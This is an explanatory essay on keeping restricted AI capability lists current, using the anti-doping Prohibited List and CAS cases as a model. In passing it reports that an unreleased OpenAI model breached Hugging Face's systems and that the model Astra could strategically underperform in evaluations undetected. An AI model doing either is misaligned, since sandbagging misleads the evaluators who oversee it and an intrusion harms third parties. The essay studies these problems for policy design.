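# Keeping lists of restricted AI capabilities up to date: scheduled and emergency revision, with the anti-doping Prohibited List as the model

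## What a restricted capability list is and how the anti-doping list works

A restricted capability list is a published list of AI capabilities or uses that its issuer forbids or allows only under stated conditions. An entry may name an ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, or a use, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Governments issue some of these lists, and AI companies write others for their own models. The lists go out of date because AI systems keep gaining abilities that the drafters had not seen.

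A restricted capability list can fail by omitting a dangerous new ability, so that a developer breaks no rule by releasing a model that has it. It can also fail if the issuer changes it so often, or words it so vaguely, that a developer acting in good faith cannot tell what it forbids. Fixing one problem tends to cause the other. Constant revision closes gaps but makes it hard for developers to keep up with the current rules, and wording broad enough to cover unforeseen abilities also restricts many harmless ones.

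Sport has had to keep a list of restrictions up to date for more than twenty years. New drugs keep appearing, and athletes need to know what is banned before they compete, so the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) reissues its list of banned substances and methods, the Prohibited List, at least once a year. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of how far this practice applies to AI. Anyone who wants to borrow from it has to justify each feature separately, which requires some knowledge of how the system works.

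### How the anti-doping system works

WADA was founded in 1999, and the Olympic movement and the world's governments fund it equally. The system's basic text, the *World Anti-Doping Code*, took effect in 2004, and its newest edition applies from 1 January 2027. The International Standards under the Code are just as mandatory, but WADA's Executive Committee can revise them without reopening the Code. The Prohibited List is one of eight such standards, according to World Rugby's *WADA publishes 2026 Prohibited List*. Full rewrites of the Code have come five or six years apart, so the List can change every year while the principles behind it mostly stay the same.

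The Code binds the organisations that sign it, including the International Olympic Committee, the federations that run each sport worldwide, national Olympic committees, national anti-doping organisations and the organisers of major events. WADA was monitoring more than 350 signatories in 2021, according to *Billiards Sports in the Code Signatories of WADA’s Code*, a notice from the world billiards confederation (WCBS). Each signatory must write the core provisions into its own rules without substantive change, and athletes accept those rules as a condition of taking part. Governments commit themselves separately through a 2005 UNESCO convention, which 189 countries had ratified by the time of LawInSport's *Mauritania becomes 189th country to ratify UNESCO Anti-Doping Convention*.

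A signatory that neglects its duties risks a fine, the loss of Olympic funding, the removal of its country's flag from events or a bar on hosting them. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) settles disputes over these penalties. By default, a new edition of the List takes effect under every signatory's rules three months after WADA publishes it, without a vote by signatories on whether to adopt it.

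The rule that matters most to athletes is strict liability. Athletes are responsible for any prohibited substance that a laboratory finds in their samples, and the anti-doping organisation does not have to show intent, fault, negligence or even knowledge. The amount does not matter, except for substances with a stated limit. A panel considers fault later, when it sets the penalty. For the large group of drugs that WADA calls Specified Substances, which athletes are more likely to have taken for reasons other than performance, the standard ban is two years. The ban rises to four years if the violation is proved intentional, and an athlete who shows no significant fault may receive only a reprimand.

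This rule is harsh, and it is hard to defend unless athletes can find out in advance what they must avoid. The Code makes them responsible for knowing what is on the List, which is fair only if the List is public, has a clear start date and uses terms that a team doctor can check against a medicine packet. WADA's *Prohibited List* for 2026 meets this standard by sorting its entries into lettered sections and specifying when each section's ban applies.

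| Section | What it covers | When the ban applies |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Drugs that no health authority currently approves for human treatment and that no other section covers | At all times |
| S1 | Anabolic agents, such as testosterone | At all times |
| S2 | Peptide hormones and growth factors, such as erythropoietin (EPO) | At all times |
| S3 | Beta-2 agonists, common in asthma inhalers | At all times, with permitted doses for some |
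| S4 | Hormone and metabolic modulators, such as insulins | At all times |
| S5 | Diuretics and masking agents | At all times |
| M1–M3 | Methods: manipulation of blood, chemical and physical manipulation (including tampering with samples), gene and cell doping | At all times |
| S6 | Stimulants, such as cocaine | In competition |
| S7 | Narcotics | In competition |
| S8 | Cannabinoids | In competition |
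| S9 | Glucocorticoids | In competition |
| P1 | Beta-blockers | In particular sports |

Beta-blockers have their own section because they help only in some disciplines, where they may improve control or steadiness, according to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Understand the Prohibited List*. Context also matters for the in-competition sections, which apply only during a period that normally starts at 11:59 p.m. on the day before the event. An athlete who took a listed stimulant in training commits a violation only if it still shows up in a sample from that period. AI lists work similarly when they restrict a model's release but permit its development.

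Some entries name a single compound and others a whole class. Catch-all clauses cover unnamed drugs that resemble named ones or lack medical approval. A few entries depend on quantity. For example, athletes may inhale up to 1,600 micrograms of salbutamol, a common asthma drug, in 24 hours. A urine concentration above 1,000 nanograms per millilitre counts as a positive test unless the athlete proves, through a controlled study, that a permitted dose caused it.

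### The lists that exist for AI in late 2026

AI has nothing on this pattern. It has a scatter of lists from different issuers, and their force ranges from statute to good intentions.

The most detailed lists come from AI companies, in their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes its capability thresholds (the levels of AI ability at which restrictions or safeguards begin to apply) and what it will do on reaching them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine company policies in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and described each policy as unique. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* compares 2025 versions, in which the terms also differ: Anthropic uses "Capability Thresholds", Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", and OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical"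 capabilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example of a restricted capability list. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold in any of them needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and the framework commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be enough. The list's weakness is that OpenAI both issues it and is restricted by it, so the company can rewrite it at will. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

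Both failures show up when outsiders grade these documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, so their lists can miss new dangers. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, which makes it impossible to tell whether a company is following its list. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more than it writes down. The frameworks have since become fuller, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

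Two laws now give these private lists some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that the law leaves unclear what a violation is. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, by signing a Code of Practice and giving regulators a framework that meets its criteria. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must also compile a list of further risks through a set process, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares with each company's own framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a single document meant to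 satisfy both laws. OpenAI (2026) described its own Preparedness Framework as still the foundation, so the company has two overlapping documents to keep current, while the EU and California each amend their requirements through their own procedures.

The AI Act itself contains the nearest thing AI has to a statutory banned list. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post, summarises the eight practices that the Act's Article 5 then prohibited:

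- manipulating people in ways that impair their decisions and cause harm
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability
- social scoring
- predicting crime from a personality profile alone
- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build biometric databases
- inferring emotions at work or school
- sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data
- identifying people in public by live biometrics for law enforcement, with exceptions

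The Act backs these bans with fines, but according to the post, the bans apply only to selling and using such systems, so a company could still build one internally. A separate list covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which the Act permits if the provider meets duties such as risk management and human oversight. Both lists cover uses, so neither includes general abilities, such as a model's ability to find flaws in software.

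Export controls are also lists. In the United States, according to the same post, supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence whatever the supplier intended. The AI entries have mostly covered advanced chips and the machines that make them. These entries restrict what goes into AI development, so they don't limit which capabilities a developer who already has the chips can build.

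International red lines are still mostly proposals. The closest thing to an agreed one dates from November 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed human control over military decisions that involve AI. Neither side had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two governments appear far apart on anything broader (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

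No single body issues one list for all AI developers, and none has WADA's means of enforcing a list. An athlete who rejects the Code cannot compete in the Olympics, which is enough to make most serious athletes accept it. A developer who dislikes one jurisdiction's list can often sell somewhere else. Much of the anti-doping procedure could still work within a single regulator or company, but its near-universal reach depends on a means of enforcement that AI does not have at present.

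### Where drugs and AI capabilities differ

Even a world AI agency with WADA's powers would find capabilities harder to list than drugs, because capabilities are a matter of degree. Stanozolol, an anabolic steroid, has the same structure in every sample, and a competent laboratory can detect it without asking the athlete anything. By contrast, one of the two versions of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity requires that a model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. That wording leaves open how many systems count as "many" and how hardened they must be.

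OpenAI's use of this threshold shows how much judgement it requires. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had yet to release, had reached Critical. By 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that it had. Astra's status was therefore uncertain for more than three weeks, and the Prohibited List has little room for an uncertain status.

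The lawyer's post argues that AI rules should copy the bright lines of nuclear arms control, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. It says that a ban that refers only to a catastrophic outcome takes effect too late, and that companies will game a vague one. The post seems right about what a good entry needs, but plutonium can be measured in kilograms, while there is no agreed unit for deception or autonomous replication, two of the capabilities it uses as examples. WADA can handle matters of degree when it has a concentration to measure, as it does with the salbutamol limit.

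Measurement is also harder because the result depends on how much effort the testers put in. A model may fail a task when given a plain prompt but succeed with better tools, more attempts or a program that breaks the work into steps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Critical abilities to Astra "with the right tools and access". Stelling and colleagues add that such tooling can improve after release, so the threat can change even if the model does not. Anti-doping laboratories can similarly reanalyse old samples that earlier tests had cleared, but a better test only detects what was already in the sample, while better tools can extend what a model is able to do.

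Some models can also distort their test results. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model does worse in an evaluation than it would in real conditions, and in 2025 OpenAI listed it as an area that needed more research. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could strategically underperform without being detected. These were adversarial tests in which OpenAI largely instructed the model to evade its monitors, and in the company's other evaluations Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. The results still show that a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Athletes also cheat, by taking masking agents or swapping samples, and the List bans both, but a urine sample can't change its own result the way a model can.

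In sport, laboratories that WADA has accredited or approved analyse the samples, and the athlete has no say in how thoroughly they do it. In AI, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, dangerous abilities become known first to the technical teams that work directly with the model. Those teams belong to the company that a listing would restrict, and that company chooses which tests to run, how much effort to put into them and usually when to tell anyone. OpenAI announced its August finding within a day of reaching it, but it did so by choice. The US executive order of 2023 obliged developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government until its reversal in January 2025, but it never required them to report particular capabilities. A designer drug is also known at first only to the people who make and use it, but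 once a laboratory has identified the compound, it can search everyone's samples for it without the maker's help, whereas an AI list-maker would depend on the developer's cooperation every time.

The lawyer's post argues that strict liability should carry over to AI, citing export controls, product liability and data protection law as fields that already penalise a risky state of affairs without proof of intent. One good argument for this is that if a rule punished only what developers knew, those who tested least would be safest from punishment. But an athlete can refuse a supplement, whereas a developer may train a model for ordinary purposes and discover a listed ability in it months later, if at all. The Code's compromise looks like the most promising part to borrow. It establishes the violation regardless of fault and then bases the penalty on fault, so a developer that had tested thoroughly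 and reported promptly could expect a light penalty. Even that would be unfair if the list entry were too vague for careful developers to tell whether it covered their model.

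## Writing entries that hold between revisions

Even if an issuer revises its list every year, a chemist can alter a steroid or an AI company can release several models between editions. The issuer guards against this mainly through the wording of its entries. It can name an item, describe a category and give examples, or add a catch-all clause.

### Names, categories and catch-alls

WADA's *Prohibited List 2026* uses all three. Its narcotics section covers only thirteen named drugs and the derivatives of one of them, fentanyl. An athlete can check it in a minute, but a drug that does much the same thing as a named one can still be allowed. For example, oxycodone is on the List, but WADA only monitors its close relative hydrocodone in 2026, according to the Athletics Integrity Unit.

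The Prohibited List's section on glucocorticoids, which are anti-inflammatory drugs such as cortisone, covers every one that an athlete injects or swallows. The sixteen it names are only examples, so a new one needs no new entry. This works because pharmacologists broadly agree on what a glucocorticoid is, and it works less well for a looser term like "stimulant".

Catch-all clauses cover items that are unknown when a list is published. The standard example is tetrahydrogestrinone (THG), a steroid made to escape doping tests. WADA could not have named it before anti-doping scientists learned of it in 2003. The 2026 List names THG, but WADA will not know about the next such drug in advance.

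The List's broadest catch-all is section S0, which covers any pharmacological substance that is "not addressed by any of the subsequent sections of the List" and has "no current approval by any governmental regulatory health authority for human therapeutic use". Because the approval can come from "any" authority, approval by a single government takes a drug out of S0 everywhere. The word "current" brings in drugs that their makers have discontinued, and "human" brings in drugs that only vets may use.

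S0 spares WADA the work of studying each new drug, because it relies on whether medical regulators have approved the drug. But this also means that a drug's status can change without WADA doing anything. A drug leaves S0 as soon as one country approves it. Unless another section already covers it, athletes may then use it until WADA adds it to one. To be sure that S0 doesn't apply, an athlete has to find an approval somewhere in the world.

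The other catch-all extends the sections on steroids, peptide hormones, masking agents and stimulants to "other substances with a similar chemical structure or similar biological effect(s)". It covers both a known molecule with one part moved and an unrelated molecule with a similar effect. The clause sets no threshold for similarity, and its wording leaves some doubt about what a substance should be compared with.

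WADA reduces that doubt by adding names over time. For 2026 it added flmodafinil and fladrafinil, which WADA's *Summary of Major Modifications and Explanatory Notes* describes as potent analogues of two stimulants already on the List, modafinil and adrafinil. Sellers were marketing the two added compounds as supplements. The List already banned them because its stimulants section opens with "all stimulants", but an athlete reading a label can now search for the exact name. Where labels vary, the List also gives several names for one compound. Methylhexaneamine, a stimulant that caused years of disputes, also appears as 4-methylhexan-2-amine, 1,3-dimethylamylamine and 1,3-DMAA.

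Naming a substance can change the penalty as well as clarify the ban. An unnamed stimulant always counts as a Specified Substance, the group with the lighter default penalties. WADA listed flmodafinil and fladrafinil by name as non-Specified stimulants, which raised the likely penalty.

### What happened when athletes disputed the clauses

The similarity clause had an early test at the Athens Olympics in 2004. María Luisa Calle Williams, a Colombian cyclist, came third in the points race after taking a migraine medicine that a doctor with her delegation had prescribed. The laboratory found heptaminol in her urine. It later emerged that the medicine contained not heptaminol but a related drug, isometheptene, which turned into heptaminol during the analysis. The 2004 List named neither drug. Two days after the race, WADA wrote to the International Olympic Committee (IOC) that heptaminol was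 similar to listed stimulants, and two days after that the IOC took away her medal.

She appealed, and a Court of Arbitration for Sport panel set limits on the clause in *Maria Luisa Calle Williams v. International Olympic Committee* (2005). WADA had argued that the list of stimulants was open, so every stimulant was prohibited unless WADA was only monitoring it. The panel unanimously disagreed. Whoever relies on the clause must name the listed substance that the new one resembles. The panel noted that WADA had not banned caffeine and nicotine, which are also stimulants. It added that a rule simply banning "stimulants" would most likely fail the test of clarity and predictability.

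The panel also held that athletes may dispute a ruling that a drug is similar to a listed one, although they may not dispute an item's presence on the List. A committee of specialists from across sport had considered the named items, whereas WADA's own staff had made this ruling alone. The panel said that the new drug must also meet two of the three criteria WADA applies when it adds a substance, because it would be absurd to ban an unnamed drug on weaker grounds than a named one.

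The remaining question was the chemistry, on which two respected experts disagreed. Olivier Rabin of WADA compared isometheptene to amphetamine, ephedrine and cocaine because they all act on the same part of the nervous system. Martial Saugy, head of the Lausanne anti-doping laboratory, replied that this group was far too broad to count as one kind of drug, since it ranges from treatments for allergic shock to nasal decongestants. A majority of the panel found that the IOC had not proved similarity. Calle Williams got her medal back in October 2005, almost fourteen months after losing it. The List named both drugs from January 2006.

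A 2009 case against four Jamaican sprinters, Yohan Blake, Marvin Anderson, Allodin Fothergill and Lansford Spence, ended differently. They tested positive for methylhexaneamine at their national championships in June, after taking a supplement called Muscle Speed. The List named tuaminoheptane but did not yet name methylhexaneamine. *Officialdom and the athletes (Part II)* (Sangster, 2010) sets out the arguments. Two chemists testified for the athletes that the compounds have the same formula, C7H17N, but different structures, and that small structural changes can give a molecule quite different properties. The Jamaica Anti-Doping Commission relied on a WADA paper, according to which the compounds differ only in the position of one methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) and methylhexaneamine was already known as a stimulant.

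A disciplinary panel cleared the four on 9 August. On 14 September an appeals tribunal reversed the decision, reprimanded them and banned them for three months. By then the two sides had agreed on most of the facts, according to Doping.nl's *JADCO vs Yohan Blake, Marvin Anderson, Allodin Fothergill & Lansford Spence*. The Commission accepted that the athletes had researched the product and that the manufacturer's website had misled them.

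Besides the three-month bans, the ambiguity kept the four out of the world championships in Berlin, which began six days after the first panel cleared them. Jamaica's athletics federation had hoped to enter them but left them out after a warning that a guilty verdict on appeal could prejudice the whole team. Sangster adds that the delay hurt the men's relay squad's preparation. WADA named methylhexaneamine on the 2010 List.

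The same stimulant came before the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) again in *Nesta Carter vs IOC*. Carter had run in Jamaica's winning relay team at the 2008 Olympics, and laboratories found methylhexaneamine when they reanalysed his old sample. By 2008 the List covered "all stimulants", which is close to the wording that the 2005 panel had doubted. Carter's panel, however, relied on the drug's similarity to tuaminoheptane and found no breach of legal certainty. The Sports Integrity Initiative reported that Carter's appeal failed in May 2018 and that he and his teammates Michael Frater, Usain Bolt and Asafa Powell lost their gold medals.

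Two substances at Essendon, an Australian rules football club, raise separate problems, though they are often discussed together. In 2012 the club's sports scientist, Stephen Dank, ran a programme of injections. Most players signed forms consenting to four substances, including AOD-9604 and "Thymosin", and the forms stated that the treatment complied with WADA's rules.

AOD-9604 is a fragment of growth hormone that no government had approved as a medicine. In February 2013 a report by the Australian Crime Commission, a federal agency, indicated that it was not banned. On 22 April WADA announced that it was banned under S0 (IWF, *WADA statement on substance AOD-9604*, 2013). The Australian Sports Anti-Doping Authority (ASADA) agreed with WADA and denied ever having advised anyone otherwise, according to the AFL (2013), the league in which Essendon plays. A television programme had reported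 that ASADA advised in 2012 that the substance was not banned (SBS, *AFL boss guarded on Bombers drug case*).

On a plain reading, S0 covered a drug that no authority had approved, so the error seems to have been the Crime Commission's rather than a fault in the wording. But the mistake gave the players a good argument. InDaily's *Essendon silence after Watson bombshell* (2013) quotes a defence from the club's website, which was that nobody else could be blamed for an error a government body had made four times in a report it spent six to nine months preparing. In August the AFL issued no charges against players over the drug, although Essendon's captain had admitted taking it. The AFL said its information did not attribute a specific violation to any individual. No tribunal ever decided whether S0 had given the players fair warning.

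The players were banned for using thymosin beta-4. The argument was about which thymosin was in the syringes, and the status of thymosin beta-4 itself was never seriously in dispute. The name "thymosin" covers a family of more than 27 compounds, some of which athletes are allowed to use. An AFL tribunal cleared all 34 players in March 2015 because it was not satisfied that any of them had received thymosin beta-4. WADA appealed, and in January 2016 CAS gave them two-year bans, of which about a year remained to serve.

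The Court of Arbitration for Sport's decision in *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Thomas Bellchambers et al* shows how much checking a tribunal will expect, though it shows little about catch-all clauses. The panel refused to shorten the bans because no player had called a hotline, searched for Thymosin online or asked the club doctor about it. One player remembered staff comparing the programme to walking to the end of a cliff without going over, and the panel thought that people who heard this should have asked questions. Sport Resolutions later relayed a claim that thymosin beta-4 had been missing from ASADA's own version of the list. If so, that is a reason to have one official text and no local copies.

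### Should anyone be punished under a clause they could not interpret?

People should be able to find out what a rule forbids before they break it, and the similarity clause makes that hard. The Sports Integrity Initiative wrote that Carter would have needed to be a chemist to know that methylhexaneamine was banned in 2008. Even a chemist might not have known, since the two chemists in the Jamaican case thought the clause didn't apply and the specialists in the Calle Williams case disagreed. The CAS ruling in Carter's case established that the ban was lawful, but not how a sprinter was supposed to know about it.

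Publishing examples partly solves this problem. Each example settles whether the named drug is prohibited, and since the 2005 award, tribunals can also compare new drugs with it. But WADA can only publish an example after it learns of a drug, so examples don't help the first athletes to take a new one.

Advance rulings would help them more. WADA already runs a hotline, and CAS counted the Essendon players' failure to use one against them. But a telephone answer is of little use if people can later disagree about what it was, which is roughly what happened with AOD-9604. A useful ruling is in writing, comes from the body that will enforce the rule, protects whoever relied on it, and ideally is published. WADA's statement of April 2013 had most of these qualities, but it came a season too late to help Essendon.

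Lighter penalties deal with the cases that remain. The Jamaicans got only three months because the List had not named the drug, and CAS cut an Australian rugby league player's ban for the same stimulant from two years to six months, according to The Hindu's *CAS ruling gives fresh hope for MHA offenders*. But Carter's teammates still lost their medals, although nobody had found a banned drug in their samples. WADA also doesn't lighten penalties for unnamed steroids and peptide hormones, perhaps because innocent reasons for taking them are rarer. That makes sense if the aim is to deter people from designing drugs around the List.

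Together these measures make a catch-all clause defensible, provided the issuer also has to prove the resemblance, as it did in 2005. They seem easier to justify for AI developers than for athletes. Unlike a cyclist with a migraine, a company with lawyers and a testing team can reasonably be expected to ask whether the clause covers a doubtful model before releasing it, although no one in AI has the authority to answer.

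*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* makes a different argument for precise limits, that companies will treat vague AI rules as they treat tax law, staying just inside the letter of the rules while getting perhaps 80% of what the rules were meant to prevent. The tax comparison can also support a catch-all rule. Tax planners benefit from precise rules because they can see exactly where the limits are, and many countries have responded with general anti-avoidance rules that cover schemes nobody had listed.

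### One AI entry written three ways

Suppose an issuer wants to restrict AI systems that can break into well-defended computers. With numbers chosen only for illustration, it could write any of these:

- A named item: "A system that, in the standard test set-up and without human help, builds working attacks on at least 10 of the 50 programs in the test set."
- A category with examples: "Systems that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in well-defended software without human help, for example by taking control of a fully updated server or escaping a web browser's protections."
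- A catch-all clause: "Any other system that gives its user a similar ability to break into well-defended computers, or that a developer has derived from a listed system."

The named item doesn't cover a model that succeeds on 9 of the 50 programs, and the developer can know this before release, which is the main advantage of this form. But scores depend partly on chance. A model with an 18% chance of success on each program has an expected score of 9, yet it will score 10 or more in about 41% of test runs. A model with a 22% chance on each program, which the issuer would want the item to cover, will score below 10 about 31% of the time. With 500 programs and a limit of 100, the weaker model would reach the limit only about 13% of the time, but somebody has to write those programs, keep them secret so that developers can't train on them, and replace them when they leak.

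The category probably restricts the same model, because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in some programs. Much weaker models can do this too, including ones that software maintainers use to find their own bugs. The wording doesn't specify a quantity, and adding a word like the "many" in OpenAI's Critical threshold wouldn't specify one either.

If the catch-all treats near misses as similar, a limit of 10 has no effect, because a model that scores 9 has an ability similar to that of a model that scores 10. The clause should therefore cover different means of reaching the same result and leave out lesser degrees of an ability that a named entry already measures. WADA makes comparable exceptions. A permitted dose of inhaled salbutamol is not a violation merely because it resembles a larger one, and the stimulants section expressly excludes caffeine and nicotine.

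A second model breaks in by telephoning a company's staff in a cloned voice, talking one of them into revealing a password, and logging in. It scores zero on the test set, so the named item does not cover it, and the category does not cover it because there was no software flaw. Only the catch-all applies. But read loosely, "a similar ability to break into well-defended computers" might cover any fluent voice model, since a criminal could use one in the same way. The 2005 CAS ruling suggests a sensible rule. The issuer would have to state which listed ability the model matches and then demonstrate the match, for example by having the model attempt the whole break-in against volunteers.

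The part of WADA's clause about similar structure doesn't carry over well to AI, because two models with the same architecture and size can have very different abilities if they were trained differently. Descent from a listed model is a better guide. The List covers the esters of steroids, fragments of growth hormone and derivatives of fentanyl, and an AI list could similarly cover models that a developer has made by further training a listed model, or by training a smaller model on its outputs. Such a model may have lost the dangerous ability, so the list should presume that it is covered but let the developer rebut this with tests.

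S0 would be even harder to borrow. It works because governments already approve medicines for reasons unrelated to sport, and most athletes have no need for an unapproved one. Governments have no general approval process for AI models, so a clause covering every unapproved model would cover almost all of them. That would amount to a licensing scheme, which a legislature may want but should not create by accident.

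None of the three forms does well on both models, so an issuer would do better to combine them, with different consequences for each. A model that matched the named item would face the full restriction. If a model fell within the category, its developer would have to test it thoroughly and report the results. If it fell under the catch-all, the developer would have to hold the release until the issuer gave a written ruling, which would be due by a set deadline, and would risk a fine only for releasing without asking. The broadest wording would then have the mildest automatic effect, which is fairer than the arrangement Carter faced.

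### What a limit should be measured in

The named item above measures success at a task. That is close to what an issuer cares about, but the score depends on how hard the testers try, and someone has to think of the right task in advance. An issuer could instead limit a general quantity that tends to rise with ability. The lawyer's post predicts that if nobody gives policymakers something better, they will choose the computing power used in training because it is the easiest thing to measure, and that companies will then optimise around it.

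In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a different quantity. They proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards as the condition for passing each one, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their yardstick, which came from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or part of a word, assigns probabilities to what might come next. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came, then

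perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options each time. A lower perplexity is better. Perplexity appeals to list-makers because it is a single number on a continuous scale and doesn't depend on how skilfully testers equip a model with tools. An issuer can also set a limit without first guessing which dangerous ability will appear next.

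Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at, say, breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so a company near the limit could keep adding abilities that don't count towards it.

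Suppose a model gives each correct word a probability of one half, for a perplexity of 2. Its developer could game this measure by mixing the model's predictions equally with random guesses across the whole vocabulary. The correct word's probability would fall to about a quarter and the perplexity would rise to about 4. But the model's most likely word would stay the same at every step, so a user who always took that word would see no difference. An inspector would catch a trick this crude, but only with full access.

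Kaplan's objections look decisive against perplexity as the unit for an entry like the one on break-ins, since a perplexity score doesn't show whether a model can take over a server. They matter less if a limit on perplexity or computing power only determines which models must undergo the expensive tests. But a company could still use reinforcement learning to build a dangerous model without triggering those tests, so the issuer would want a second trigger, perhaps a cheap test of the abilities themselves.

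WADA's limits are also indirect measures, and WADA expects people to cheat on them. Ephedrine counts as a violation only above 10 micrograms per millilitre of urine, and pseudoephedrine only above 150. A diuretic can dilute urine and lower the reading, so if a sample also contains a diuretic or another masking agent, any quantity of either stimulant counts, unless the athlete has medical exemptions for both the stimulant and the masking agent. An AI list could have a similar rule. If a developer had trained a model on the secret test set, or trained it to underperform, the limit would no longer apply and any sign of the listed ability would count.

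## Deciding what evidence is enough

An issuer has to decide whether an item belongs on the list, usually with little evidence, because the drug or AI ability is new and few people have studied it. WADA has a formal test for this decision, but outside scientists have criticised both the test and the evidence behind its results.

### The two-of-three test and its new wording

Article 4.3 of the Code lets WADA list a substance or method that meets any two of three criteria:

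- it enhances sport performance, or has the potential to
- it poses an actual or potential risk to the athlete's health
- its use violates the spirit of sport, a set of values that the Code describes in its introduction

An item that can mask other doping goes on the List even if it meets none of the three.

A potential effect is enough to meet the performance or health criterion. No single criterion is compulsory, so WADA can ban a drug that doesn't improve performance. WADA can also decline to ban a substance that meets two criteria, because the Code only requires it to consider a ban.

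Until the end of 2026, the performance and health criteria require "medical or other scientific evidence, pharmacological effect or experience". Under the 2027 Code, they will require only WADA's own determination, made after consulting the list expert group. The spirit-of-sport criterion already works this way. The masking rule keeps the old wording, so from January 2027 WADA will need evidence to list a drug as a masking agent but only its own determination to list one as a stimulant.

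WADA described the change as a clarification that it also decides whether an item meets each criterion. This is mostly right for named items, because athletes already could not dispute a listing and both editions give WADA sole discretion.

Still, the new text replaces a standard of evidence with a rule about who decides and whom they must consult first. Under the old text, critics could check the List against that standard. From January they can ask only whether WADA consulted its experts, whose advice it doesn't have to follow.

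The change could also matter in court when the List does not name a drug, because the Calle Williams panel applied the same two-of-three test to unnamed drugs. An anti-doping organisation could argue that WADA's determination settles whether a drug meets the test. The athlete could reply that WADA must consult the expert group first, which its staff had not done in 2004. No panel can rule on this before the new Code takes effect.

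An AI issuer would do better to copy the old wording. If an entry rests only on the issuer's determination, a developer can't tell which result would have kept the item off the list, and the issuer's successors won't know what to recheck when they consider removing it. Publishing a paragraph of reasons for each entry would solve both problems with little work.

### How much evidence WADA has

WADA's experts often have little evidence to go on, according to its science director, Olivier Rabin. In an interview published as *An explanation of how the World Anti-Doping Agency decides which substances* (2016), he said the real challenge was substances with almost no scientific literature, for which his experts had to extrapolate from similar compounds. Where studies did exist, they had often tested the drug on patients. A drug that helps a sick person may do nothing for a healthy one, and elite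 athletes have an unusual physiology even among healthy people. WADA can't ethically give athletes banned drugs to find out.

When an interviewer asked whether WADA had written guidance on how to weigh studies, Rabin mentioned none. He said the experts judge where the evidence points and give more weight to an article in *Nature* than to one published online without peer review. Some organisations that WADA consults hold opposite views on the same drug because medical practice differs between countries. When studies of the cold remedy pseudoephedrine disagreed, WADA ran its own to find the dose that mattered.

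Outsiders have since measured the gap. Heuberger and Cohen (2018), in *Review of WADA Prohibited Substances*, applied the standard that doctors apply to new medicines. They looked for double-blind randomised trials, in which neither the subjects nor the researchers know who received the drug. The subjects had to be trained, and the trial had to measure something close to real sport, such as a timed race. They sorted the 23 classes of substance on the 2018 List as follows:

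| Result | Number of classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence of better performance | 5 | Anabolic agents, beta-2 agonists, stimulants, glucocorticoids, beta-blockers |
| Good evidence, but only in untrained people | 1 | Growth hormone |
| No well-designed studies | 11 | Metabolic modulators, S0 |
| Well-designed studies, no relevant benefit | 6 | EPO, narcotics, cannabinoids |

No class had good evidence of a benefit in endurance sports. All the positive evidence came from 11 studies with 266 subjects, 64 of whom were untrained people in a growth hormone study. Without them, the evidence for the five classes with good evidence came from 202 people, including ten who hopped on one leg in the only study supporting glucocorticoids.

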